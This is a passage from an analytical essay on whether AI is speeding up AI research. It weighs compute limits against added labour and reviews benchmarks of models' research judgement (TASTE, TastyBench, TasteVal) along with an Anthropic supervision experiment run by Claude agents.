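These figures allow a rough test of the compute ceiling. The next table shows how much extra labour AI would have to supply to produce different rates of progress. It assumes that AI caused all the acceleration, that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, and, as before, that labour and compute have equal weights.

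| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed, ρ = 0 | Labour needed, ρ = −0.4 | Labour needed, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.9 times | 9 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 17 times | impossible |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times | 460 times | impossible |

Staff report a 12-fold gain, which lies between the 7.8 and 17 in the middle row, so it fits the sceptics' elasticity about as well as Davidson's. But the middle row seems to rule out a ρ of −1, which would cap algorithmic progress at twice its earlier pace.

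### Extra chips as a rival explanation

Even that conclusion depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He calculates that if Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to the gain from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

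In Greenblatt's formula, if AI triples the work that researchers do and the company also triples their compute, research goes three times as fast. If compute stays fixed, the same increase in work makes research only 1.83 times as fast.

The published index scores cannot rule out even a very strict compute limit, because a modest increase in chips would also be enough to reconcile the two. With ρ at −1 and 12 times the labour, algorithmic progress could be 2.8 times as fast if experiment compute were about 60% above its earlier trend.

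More compute can hide such a limit for years. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. In Greenblatt's formula, that alone would raise research effort about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research effort would rise about fivefold, but AI would account for only a factor of 2.

Staff growth is a similar complication, although Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. Another is that the period METR measured began in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress.

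### Whether AI can judge research

The evidence on coding is mainly about speed. AI's research judgement is harder to test, and the results so far depend heavily on who sets the goal and how soon the answer becomes clear.

AI does best when someone else has set a measurable goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

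Anthropic has also tested a more open-ended kind of judgement, using records of its researchers' work with Claude. Its staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. They gave various models only the work up to that point and had each propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

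Because these were moments when people had chosen badly, Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models won only about 20% of the time in those cases. If both rates applied generally, a model would beat researchers more than half the time only if at least about two thirds of the researchers' choices were bad.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge research before anyone has done it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model answers correctly if it prefers the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

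Scores from other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues treat as the expert score. The 19 models they tested scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores did not improve steadily across models released between late 2025 and August 2026. Only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. With so many models and so few pairs, one score of 60% would not be surprising even if no model had any judgement. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

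Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

Disagreements among the researchers affect how to interpret the models' scores. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The expert score of 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone saw a clear difference. Because the researchers' preferences define the right answer, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

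TastyBench, an earlier test, used citations instead of expert judgments. It had models rank 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, then compared their rankings with how quickly each paper gathered citations. Models from late 2025 did poorly when they were given only a summary of each paper's main idea. But people had not taken the same test, and a paper can gather citations because its subject is fashionable.

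Models have done better at predicting the results of experiments, with 77.1% accuracy in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. A benchmark result gives a model a clear answer to learn from. People who judge a research proposal often disagree about whether it is worth pursuing, and the answer may stay unclear for years.

### Whether better judgement saves compute

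These tests of judgement don't measure how much compute a discovery takes, which is the quantity in dispute. We can only convert their scores into compute by making assumptions. For example, if the values of experiments follow an exponential distribution, choosing the better of two experiments 60% of the time yields 10% more value than choosing at random. But in *TASTE*, a choice counts as correct if a researcher agreed with it, and such a choice may not lead to a discovery.

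Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* measures compute, and better models saved a lot of it. The eightfold gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 is striking because neither generation did better than chance on *TASTE*.

Feedback may explain this contrast. A model in *TasteVal* gets a score after each run and can correct a bad idea within hours, while in *TASTE* it has to judge a whole project in advance. So the best evidence that AI judgement saves compute comes from problems that suit small, quick experiments, where a shortage of compute is least likely to hold researchers back.

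In an Anthropic project from April 2026, two researchers spent about a week on ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. A team of Claude agents designed its own experiments and closed 97% of the gap, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined working time. Anthropic does not report how much compute the two people used, so the project doesn't show that the agents needed less for each improvement. The agents' method worked in small experiments, but Anthropic still needed larger ones to learn whether it would work on models of the size it sells, and the result did not carry over cleanly.
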